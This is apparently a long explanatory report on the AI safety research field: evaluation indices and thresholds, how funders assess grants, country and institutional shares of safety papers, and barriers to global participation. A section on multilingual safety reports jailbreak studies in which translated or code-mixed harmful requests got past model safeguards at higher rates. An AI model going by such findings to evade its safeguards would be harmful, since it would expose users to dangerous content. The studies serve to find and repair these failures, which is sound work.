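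The Index measures openness and policy positions as well as safety. One indicator records whether a company answered FLI's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an FLI-organised 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company with excellent safeguards could lose marks for opposing that ban. FLI also accepts that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones. The Index is useful for comparing what companies have promised and published, but a rise in the average grade would be weak evidence that AI had become safer.

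FLI took its benchmark evidence from TrustLLM, two Stanford benchmarks, and a set from the Center for AI Safety, rather than from AILuminate. Two of the best-known attempts at comparison therefore use different tests.

### Pass marks

Frontier developers set their own standards, usually as thresholds of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks each had a threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make weapons. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it gave such people meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold was significant help in creating or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploying them.

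Both thresholds concern roughly the same people and the same kind of danger, so a test with novices in a laboratory could inform either. However, OpenAI used 2021 as its point of comparison, and Anthropic's wording covered more types of weapon and more of the steps to an attack. Neither company specified numerically how much help would cross its threshold. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 15% with one, it is unclear whether the difference is "meaningful" or "significant". One company could therefore announce that its model had crossed its threshold while the other made no such announcement, even if the models were equally dangerous.

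The expert panel recommended that both companies make their thresholds measurable. A common threshold would do little good, however, if each company could still choose its response after a model reached it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger levels.

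The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the nearest thing to a common rule. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to be valid within the test, valid outside it, and reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. The code also asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, but lets each company choose the levels and decide which risks are acceptable. Regulators could therefore reject a badly run test more easily than they could judge a well-run test's score unacceptable.

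### How funders judge research

A safer model is only indirect evidence that a particular grant worked, so funders also need ways to judge the research itself. The easiest is to count citations, which show that other researchers noticed a paper. But new work has few citations, and citation databases often miss blog posts and company reports. A safety paper can also gain citations because it helps people build more capable models.

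Adoption by developers is closer to what funders want, since a safeguard only protects people once someone uses it. But companies prefer methods that also improve their products, such as training on human preferences. Adoption is an even worse measure for research that exposes a company's failures, because the company may have good reason to ignore it.

Most large grants depend on expert review, either by a funder's own staff or by outside panels like the one for the British institute's Alignment Project. Experts can recognise a promising idea years before it has results, but their judgments are inconsistent. In 2014, the organisers of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and one committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.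 AI safety funders could run the same check by sending some applications to two panels.

Training programmes usually report what their graduates do next. MATS, for example, reports that over 80% work in the field. An alumni survey it published in 2024 found a similar share, 78%, doing alignment work, but only 72 people, or 46% of those eligible, responded. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who stayed in the field were probably more likely to respond.

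A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows go on to safety jobs, but so do 60 of 100 similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programme then added only about 20 people to the field.

In its 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme of part-time group projects, the consultancy Arb Research estimated that 5% to 10% of participants had plausibly become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The cost was roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each such researcher. The 5% to 10% is not directly comparable with MATS's 80%, which counts everyone in the field, because Arb tried to exclude people who would have entered it without the camp. Arb's estimate is uncertain because it relied on survey answers and judgement rather than a comparison group, and the camp's organisers had commissioned the assessment.

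Funders could use their existing records of applicants and scores to evaluate grants better. The Alignment Project could follow all 101 teams it shortlisted, including those it didn't fund, for several years. It could ask experts who don't know which teams got grants to rate the teams' work, then compare teams whose original scores were close to the cut-off. The sample is small, and some rejected teams will have found money elsewhere, so this would detect only large effects. It would still be more informative than a list of what the funded teams published.

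### Whether to standardise now

The main argument against early standards is that a poor measure can become a target. If governments required a high score on TruthfulQA, for example, developers could achieve it just by training more capable models, and researchers would have a reason to work on whatever the test rewards. The network's guidance warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to favour things that are easy for a machine to score. A single target could also hide trade-offs. Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

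A standard can also become outdated quickly. In the 2025 joint test, agents gained almost nothing from using more than 2.5 million tokens, but Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might benefit from more. If a regulator wrote a 2.5-million-token limit into law, later tests could underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

The argument for setting standards now is that developers are already releasing models. Without a common method, a company can choose the test, settings and scoring rule that make its model look safest, and buyers and regulators can't easily compare it with others. Waiting for a perfect measure would leave that choice with the companies. Common methods also help small evaluators, who lack the resources to find out for themselves that a wrong file name or a badly chosen setting ruins a result.

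The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, favours improving evaluation science and best practice in parallel with longer-term standards. Its members benefit if binding requirements come later. The argument is still reasonable for the tests themselves, which will need regular replacement, but it is much weaker for reporting. A requirement to publish the exact model version, settings, number of attempts, excluded runs and grading rule would not force anyone to optimise for a bad benchmark, and it would let outsiders see when two scores are not comparable. Evaluators would still have to withhold some material, such as working jailbreaks and details that could help someone build a weapon, so regulators might need confidential access to check those tests.

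## Where the research is done

American institutions publish the most AI safety papers, followed by Chinese institutions. The size of the American lead depends on how safety research is defined and how papers with authors in more than one country are counted. The organisations best known for AI safety cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, but they publish only a minority of the papers.

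### Assigning a paper to a country

Most counts assign papers to countries by the institution each author lists, regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American total. If she later moves to Tsinghua University in Beijing, only her new papers count toward China's total.

Many papers have authors in several countries, so whoever does the counting has to decide how to divide the credit. They also have to decide whether a company's foreign office belongs to the country it is in or to the company's home country. Suppose that two authors of a paper work at American universities, one works at a Chinese university and one works at Google's office in Zurich. The credit for the paper could go to these countries in four ways:

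| Rule | United States | China | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting, by location | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, by location | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Full counting, by employer's home country | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional counting, by employer's home country | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Full counting gives one credit to every country with an author on a paper, so countries' shares of all papers can add up to more than 100%. Fractional counting divides a single credit among those countries according to their share of the authors. In an example from Hung (2025), *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, a paper with four American authors, one Chinese and one French counts as four-sixths for the United States and one-sixth each for China and France. Fractional counting avoids giving a country full credit for a small contribution, but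 it assumes that every author did the same amount of work.

Classifying authors by their employer's home country makes the Zurich author American. This method helps show which companies direct the research, but not where the experts live. The choice of method matters a lot for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. Papers by its London staff count as British if classified by location and American if classified by ownership.

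The rule for assigning papers to countries can change how the countries rank. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, lists 79 papers with at least one author in the United Kingdom and 60 with at least one in China. If only the first author counts, China leads by 51 papers to 47. British researchers seem to have joined more projects led from other countries than Chinese researchers did.

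ETO, the main source of country figures for AI safety research, uses full counting. It assigns each paper to the countries of the organisations its authors list, but its documentation does not explain how it treats a company's foreign offices.

### Country shares

In the 2018–2023 data, ETO found that 30% of AI safety articles had at least one author at an American institution, 18% had one in Europe and 12% had one in China. Among the most cited tenth of each year's articles, the shares were 44%, 17% and 18%. These figures use ETO's broad definition, which includes work on bias and robustness.

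ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019–2024, attributes 21% of articles and 30% of the most cited ones to the United States. An older edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, put the American share much higher.

| Years covered | US, all articles | China, all articles | US, most cited | China, most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
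| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Most of the apparent halving of the American share in two years must come from a change in the data or the classification. Each edition has five of its six years in common with the one before. The 2018–2023 edition had about 45,000 articles, so 30% would be roughly 13,500 American ones, while the update has only 11,829 for 2019–2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, because American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions both more accurate information about authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. The new figures are probably better, but they can't be compared with the old ones to find a trend.

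Growth rates within the new edition are a more reliable measure of the trend. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, more than five times the American rate. If both countries grew at a steady pace, the United States published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100, so the American lead is probably much smaller now than it was over the whole period (11,829 articles to 6,772). Indian output grew fastest among the ten leading countries, by 1,481%, though from a low base. Indian articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American articles and 36 for Chinese ones, partly because more of them are recent and have had less time to be cited.

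The biggest omission is research published only in Chinese. ETO includes an article only if it has an English title or abstract, and Chinese policies have made it difficult to get data on Chinese-language publications. Nobody has measured how many of China's safety articles ETO is missing, but it would have to be missing about 5,000, or more than 40% of them, for China to match the American total for 2019–2024.

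Some articles also lack information about where their authors work. ETO includes these articles in the worldwide total but may not credit them to any country, which would lower every country's share. The problem could be large, since the ten leading countries' shares add up to only 57% even under full counting. It would affect the comparison between the United States and China only if the information is missing more often for one of them. The data also exclude unpublished research, which probably leaves out more work from the United States than from most other countries, because several of the largest frontier developers are American.

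### Comparison with AI research as a whole

The order is different for AI research in general. ETO gives China 25% of all AI articles from 2019–2024 and the United States 14%, using the same sources and counting rule. China also has 33% of the most cited AI articles, compared with 24% for the United States. Dividing each country's safety articles by all of its AI articles shows how much of its research goes to safety:

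| Country | Share of the world's safety articles | Share of the world's AI articles | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 14% | 4.5% |
| Germany | 5% | 4% | 3.9% |
| Canada | 3% | 2% | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 4% | 3.2% |
| France | 2% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Italy | 2% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Japan | 2% | 3% | 1.6% |
| China | 12% | 25% | 1.5% |
| India | 4% | 10% | 1.2% |

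China ranks second in safety research because a smaller share of its AI articles are about safety, not because it lacks AI researchers. If that share had matched the United States', China would have published about 20,800 safety articles, roughly three times the actual number. The missing Chinese-language papers may matter less for this comparison, because they are missing from China's totals for both safety and AI as a whole. They would distort it only if Chinese researchers were more likely to write in Chinese about safety than about other AI topics, which could be true of policy research written for Chinese officials.

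Fractional counting also puts China well ahead in AI research as a whole. Hung attributes 35.9% of AI publications in 2025 to China, 12.4% to the European Union, 12.0% to the United States and 9.8% to India. These figures are provisional because papers from late 2025 may not be in the database yet. They come from a different database and a later year than ETO's, so the counting rule is only one possible reason for China's higher share.

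The United States still produces more notable AI models than China, with 59 to China's 35 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. That ratio, about 1.7 to 1, is very close to the two countries' ratio of safety articles. This may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that safety research develops near the companies that train models.

The pattern also varies by topic, at least in older data. In 2022, Toner and Acharya reported that robustness research had grown rapidly in both the United States and China between 2018 and 2020, with the United States ahead. In interpretability, the European Union was close behind the United States, while China was much further behind. They suggest that European privacy law may have encouraged the European work, because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Their data end before chatbots became common,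 so the present pattern could be quite different.

### Which institutions publish the papers

Under ETO's broad definition, the most productive institutions are mostly large universities. Carnegie Mellon University comes first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Tsinghua has the largest number of highly cited articles, at 145. Seven of the top ten institutions are American, two are Chinese and one is German.

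Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, has 93 articles in ETO's data, which puts it among the top ten companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. Bosch may rank highly because a broad definition of AI safety can include work on whether a self-driving car reliably recognises a pedestrian, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their research as company reports and blog posts.

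They appear near the top in the three-conference count, which uses the narrower definition. Its authors made a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then searched for those names on each safety paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model checked whether each name was an affiliation, a thank-you or just a passing mention. The results depend on what kind of link counts:

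| Type of link | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the paper | MATS (48) | Mila (46) | Google DeepMind (42) |
| Any author's affiliation | Google DeepMind (107) | OpenAI (74) | Anthropic (51) |
| Thanked as a funder | Open Philanthropy (120) | Long-Term Future Fund (10) | Future of Life Institute (8) |

The MATS fellowship and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, hold their places partly because of how the count decides which organisation led a paper. A company counts as the leader only if its own authors led the paper, so one DeepMind researcher among several university authors is not enough. A fellowship, however, can count as the leader even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. The classifier also credited Mila with leading some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. According to the count's write-up, the companies' numbers would rise considerably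 under the same treatment.

Google DeepMind led at most 42 of the 107 papers its staff co-wrote. Researchers at large companies therefore often work on projects that someone else leads, for example by mentoring a student. This can spread their knowledge to other institutions, but it also makes the companies look more dominant when papers are counted by affiliation than when they are counted by leadership.

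Authors thanked Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 120 papers, 12 times as many as the next funder but only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 with available text. Its real influence is larger, because researchers at an organisation it supports may thank that organisation or nobody at all.

The share of safety papers with a confirmed link to anything on the list fell from five out of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 with available text in 2026. The researchers who made the count estimate that their method misses only about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 150 to about 167.

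A more important reason is that the count includes papers by topic, while the list covers organisations and funders with a particular interest in safety. If a computer science professor on an ordinary university salary writes a paper about jailbreaks, it counts as a safety paper, but the search would find no link to the list. The specialist organisations have grown too, with linked papers rising from five to 150, but the total number of papers rose much faster.

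Safety research has therefore spread well beyond the community that started it. The count doesn't show whether it has also spread around the world, because papers are not sorted by country, and most of the other 804 could come from American and Chinese universities. The search also finds only organisations that its authors already knew about. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* has a similar limitation. It collected papers from 35 labs and some individual researchers, chosen partly from references in earlier work, which favours well-known groups.

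### The main centres

The San Francisco Bay Area has the largest group of specialist organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and MIRI, Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI are across the bay in Berkeley. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 55 technical safety staff, according to the 2025 headcount's rough estimate. Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, each published over 400 safety articles, according to ETO's data. A researcher in the Bay Area can change employers without moving house, or meet people from several competing companies in one day.

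London is probably the most important centre outside the United States for research on the most advanced models. It is home to the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind, which has about 30 safety researchers by the same estimate, though some are based elsewhere. Oxford and Cambridge are close by. British organisations also do a lot of the work of summarising the evidence for governments. They employ about a third of the 33 writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), roughly as many as American organisations do, although the United States publishes nearly five times as many safety articles as Britain. This may be partly because the British government started the report.

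China's research is divided among universities, state institutes and companies. ETO's data includes 162 articles from Tencent, 125 from Alibaba and 76 from Baidu, in addition to those from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) maintains a safety benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the second version of a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. These groups do not seem to publish comparable figures for their safety staff, and the 2025 headcount left out several Chinese groups, so counts of people probably understate China's role more than counts of papers do.

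China is outside the international network of safety institutes, but its researchers take part in some of the same discussions. The contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include people from Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Chinese government research academy, as well as staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. The list of contributors does not measure how much research each country does.

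Singapore is small but its research is highly cited. It falls outside the top ten countries in ETO's data, so it has fewer than 931 safety articles, but 165 of them, or at least 18%, are among the most cited. The share is about 14% for both the United States and China. Nanyang Technological University alone has 75 highly cited articles. Singapore also hosts discussions between Chinese and Western researchers, who might find it harder to meet in one another's countries.

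Canada's research is concentrated in Montreal, home to Mila and Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, and at the University of Toronto. In Germany, the Technical University of Munich published 340 safety articles, more than Microsoft, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen works on the risks of advanced models. In France, the national computer science institute, Inria, employs one of the two lead writers of the International AI Safety Report.

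Government institutes employ a small part of the workforce in most countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that members of the international network have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. The budget figure probably describes a typical institute better than it describes the true average. The paper counts eleven members, so an average of $10 million would mean $110 million in total, and the British institute alone would account for about four-fifths of that.

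The Global South has very few of these bodies. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* counts Kenya and Singapore as the network's only members from the Global South, but the World Bank classifies Singapore as a high-income country, which leaves only Kenya. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African member and proposes a continent-wide institute to do research, test systems and train people. Apart from China and India, every country in ETO's top ten is high-income. Researchers elsewhere may still do relevant work that counts of AI safety papers miss, especially under headings such as fairness or public health.

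### Research capacity in 24 countries

Papers show what researchers have produced, but not whether a government has set up a lasting programme. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, and one of its 22 indicators covers safety research. The assessors looked for a national research body or programme, government funding for safety research, an official method of assessing risk, and a national report on AI safety or risk since 2024. A country needs all four for the top tier. The second tier requires the research body or programme, the report, and either the funding or the method.

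Eleven of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for safety research, compared with 16 for setting and updating standards and five for controlling how companies deploy AI systems. The assessment found that high-income countries generally had stronger foundations for safety research.

The indicator is more useful for comparing government arrangements than for finding where the research happens. A country could reach the top tier with a small institute, a modest grant scheme, one risk framework and one report. A country whose universities published thousands of safety papers would reach only the fourth of the five tiers if its government had done none of these things. Canada and Ethiopia could get the same tier despite a large difference in the number of researchers, because the assessors checked whether each arrangement existed, not how big it was.

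The authors are mainly Chinese. The writing group came from Renmin University of China, Beijing-AISI, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. China is one of the 24 countries, so some of the authors assessed their own institutions. Most of the criteria are factual, such as whether a funding programme exists, which limits bias, but the authors still chose the countries and decided which arrangements mattered.

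The study warns against treating its results as a ranking and gives no country an overall score. It relied on public documents available by 31 August 2026, so a country that publishes little could look less prepared than it is. The sample contains 13 high-income countries but only three from the lower-middle- and low-income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), and it leaves out Kenya. Three countries are too few to show how much safety research capacity poorer countries have in general.

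## What keeps the research concentrated

Researchers outside the main centres often lack lasting access to computing power, and much of their work is part of projects that someone else designed. Case studies document both obstacles fairly well. Low pay, visa refusals and a lack of personal contacts probably matter too, but there are no good figures for how much safety research they prevent. Whether the concentration is a problem depends on the type of research. Local researchers should have an advantage in finding failures that depend on language or local institutions, but much less of an advantage in studying unreleased models.

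### Computing power and access to models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. Most tested how well models perform rather than how safe they are, but safety researchers need the same resources. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, relied on short-term computing credits from five providers and had to apply to each separately. None of the five benchmarking projects documented access to computing power beyond the current project, so the teams may be unable to repeat their tests when new models come out. None of the five documented access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a proprietary model.

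Some studies need little computing power. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 GPU-hours, or less than a day on one advanced chip, to study speech recognition in two African languages. A team in Barcelona used a single consumer-grade graphics card to test AI on fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries. Ten African clinicians and researchers were co-authors, but only for collecting images, and no African institution designed the study or analysed the results. More hardware would not have changed this, because the hospitals mainly lacked specialist staff and the authority to run an evaluation.

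Adan and colleagues rated only two of the twelve projects as highly independent, and in both of them the African team controlled the resources as well as the design. They acknowledge that this link is partly circular, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. The study shows that many teams depend on support that a provider could end, but not that any team softened its findings as a result.

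Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and argues that this makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. Universities in rich countries usually can't look inside proprietary models either. Lack of access to the insides of these models therefore explains why research is concentrated around the developers better than it explains the gap between rich and poor countries.

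### Research agendas set elsewhere

A country can take part in research without controlling it, as Kenya did in the joint tests by government institutes. In the multilingual test, Kenyan staff labelled answers in Kiswahili, following a guide that Singapore's institute had written. They had a larger role in the July 2025 test of AI agents, writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools.

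The published reports record no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of the joint tests. Canada is a rich country with a strong AI research community, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Either country may have preferred to specialise in languages, and the reports may leave out some of what participants did.

Funders also influence agendas from a distance. Researchers everywhere have a reason to propose what the few large grantmakers already want, but a researcher in Berkeley can meet them and argue for a different idea more easily than a researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta can.

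### Pay, visas, contacts and language

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that large companies in rich countries offer salaries and resources that employers elsewhere can't match. They cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad. That figure covers AI in general and presumably includes moves between rich countries. Pay is very likely a large part of the explanation, but the estimate doesn't separate it from other reasons to move, such as better colleagues.

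Visa refusals have kept some people away from conferences. In 2019 the BBC reported that Canada had refused visas to more than a dozen African AI researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS in Vancouver. ICLR met in Rwanda in 2023, which made attendance easier for many Africans. Young researchers who can't attend a conference can still publish, but they can miss the chance to meet future co-authors and employers. Immigration rules may matter even more for work that people have to do in person, such as OpenAI's embedded assessments.

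Personal contacts probably matter a lot in grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their projects themselves and have approved a large grant within two weeks of first speaking to the applicant. A grantmaker can only move that fast if the applicant's reputation is easy to check, which favours people the grantmaker's colleagues already know. Open calls reach more people, but the money can still go to only a few countries. The Alignment Project's first round drew applicants from 42 countries and chose projects from eight. This doesn't show bias, because the other countries may have sent few applications or weak ones.

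Language is a further barrier. Okolo and Raji point out that many leading AI degree programmes are in the United States and Britain, and that many AI courses are in English. A lot of safety research also appears in English-language blog posts, which people who read mainly Chinese or Portuguese may never see.

### Limits on US–China collaboration

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from using its models. Chinese researchers can still study open models, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's, so the restrictions matter most for experiments that need a lot of computing power or an American company's proprietary model. China also doesn't belong to the network of institutes that runs the joint tests.

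It is unclear how much joint safety research these limits have prevented. Researchers who expect trouble with a funder, an employer or a visa officer may never propose a project, so a count of cancelled projects would miss most of the effect.

Some secrecy between the United States and China about dangerous tests is reasonable. Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks, as the British institute summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If American and Chinese researchers followed the same rule, they could compare ways of detecting deception, for example, without exchanging anything that helps an attacker.

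### Whether safeguards fail more in other languages

The argument for spreading the research more widely is that risks and failures differ by language and setting, that local researchers find them sooner, and that rules are more legitimate when more countries help make them. Recent experiments mostly support the claim about language, although the size of the effect varies greatly.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the joint multilingual test, in which Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and people checked the answers. Both models were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English, but the results for every language were within roughly 10–15% of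 the English result.

The models handled jailbreaks worst. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. These results come from one run per language and few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

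Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found a clearer gap in a much smaller experiment. He took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, machine-translated them into five languages, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Some requests came with supporting text and others did not. The table gives the number of unsafe answers.

| Language | Plain requests (of 50) | Requests with context (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
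|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Prompts in the five other languages led to 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. Gaikwad calculates that a gap with English this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0013), but he treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are 75 requests, each translated into five languages. Comparing each language with English separately avoids this problem. If there were no real difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still occur only about 0.3% to 3% of the time, depending on the language.

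The labels are a bigger weakness, because a small AI model decided which answers were unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Gaikwad also left out 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the tested model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba. Leaving them out was sensible, since they measured ability rather than safety, but it also removed a category in which the model apparently did worse in English.

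Mixing languages within a sentence, as many Hindi and English speakers do, seems to cause the largest failures. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) report in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that attacks succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time in mixed-language paraphrases. In some Arabic and Hindi cases the rate was over 90%. They think the mixing draws the model's attention away from words such as "violence" that normally trigger a refusal. The figures come from a short summary of their own earlier work, and some of the rise may be due to rewording the requests rather than mixing languages. If the result holds up, an attacker who speaks two languages could get past many safeguards without technical skill.

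### Local knowledge and legitimacy

There is less evidence that local researchers find such failures sooner. Gaikwad argues that a tester who looks only for harms on a fixed list, however thoroughly, can't notice what the list leaves out. He compares this with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

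His experiment doesn't test this argument, because he translated an existing English list. Someone in San Francisco with the same translation software could have found the same failures. A better test would compare how many new kinds of harm local evaluators and an automated attacker each find.

The joint multilingual test gives some evidence that local knowledge matters. Canadian annotators noticed that one prompt about copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is already out of copyright in Canada, so there was nothing illegal for the model to refuse. The AI judge also disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, most often because it accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. People who know the language and the law therefore need to check the tests. They don't always have to live where the language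 is most common, since the Canadian institute assessed Cantonese.

A company could fix failures after users report them, wherever the researchers are, but this works best for problems that someone hears about. Gaikwad points out that the main incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so a developer may take longer to learn of a failure that harms Yoruba speakers.

The claim about legitimacy is mainly moral, and experiments can't settle it. People have a reasonable complaint if other countries write the rules for a technology that affects them. Okolo and Raji note that most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in developing several influential sets of AI principles. The African Union's 2024 strategy lists environmental harm and threats to African values among its main risks, so wider participation would probably change the content of the rules as well as their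 acceptance. But more research in a country doesn't guarantee it a say, as Kenya's part in the joint tests shows.

### The case for concentration

Researchers often do better work near others in their field. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, the economist Enrico Moretti (2021) studied American patents from 1971 to 2007. When Kodak's decline shrank the high-tech cluster in Rochester, New York, inventors there who worked for other companies also became less productive. He estimated that spreading inventors evenly across American cities would reduce total patents by about 11%. Some of this effect probably persists in safety research, although safety papers differ from patents and video calls have made distance matter less since 2007.

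Safety researchers also have reason to cluster around frontier developers, which control the models many researchers want to study. Some experiments need more money and computing power than most institutions could obtain. Ten groups that each have a tenth of the computing power an experiment needs may learn less than one group that has all of it.

These arguments are most convincing for testing unreleased models, experiments on training very large models, and dangerous work such as evaluating whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons. A few well-equipped teams can do this research more securely than many small ones. These teams could still include people from several countries, which would make the results more credible.

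Testing safeguards in many languages, auditing public services and collecting incident reports all benefit from being spread out. Much of this work also needs few resources. Gaikwad's whole experiment took about two hours on a laptop. Banerjee and colleagues report that adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters improved safety in ten languages, so a group with modest resources could try to repair failures as well as find them.

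Theoretical research and interpretability work on small open models don't need to be done in a particular place. The main obstacle for newcomers is probably the lack of an experienced supervisor, which a remote mentor can partly solve. For these topics, it makes more sense to fund good researchers where they already live than to insist on concentrating them in a few places or spreading them evenly across countries.

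### Systems already in use

Some critics think AI safety institutes neglect the AI that affects most people in poorer countries. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in the Global South over ten years. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, though nobody knows how many are still running.

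An audit by the same researchers shows what this can miss. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The developers advertised a score of 0.94 out of 1 on a measure of how well the model ranked children by risk. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the organisations that commissioned it never published it.

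Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding rather than a lack of skill, and want development banks and charities to require independent audits of the systems they pay for. They have a stake in this, since their paper comes from Eticas, which carries out such audits. Still, their experience suggests the idea is practical. Eticas did thirteen light assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with a German development agency, and reports that each one turned up risks the developers could act on.

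Their description of the institutes' network contains two mistakes. They count eleven members, but the UK government's December 2025 notice, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists ten, as does the British institute's July 2026 post. They also call the International AI Safety Report the network's first report, but it is a separate project that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

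The claim that the institutes have "no tools for AI's present" is also overstated. The joint tests used models that were already public, and Singapore's institute has published advice on testing complete AI systems. But the main criticism is sound, because the network's official pages describe its work as measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which would not normally include a welfare ministry's scoring system. Many researchers would not call that system an AI safety problem, so the neglect partly results from how researchers define the field.

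### Programmes to widen participation

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a five-point plan that includes an African AI Safety Institute, safety benchmarks in more than 25 African languages and an annual forum under the African Union. The need is clear, since only 11 of 41 African countries in the paper's survey data showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's national institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing power of its own. A continental institute would need all three to run its own tests.

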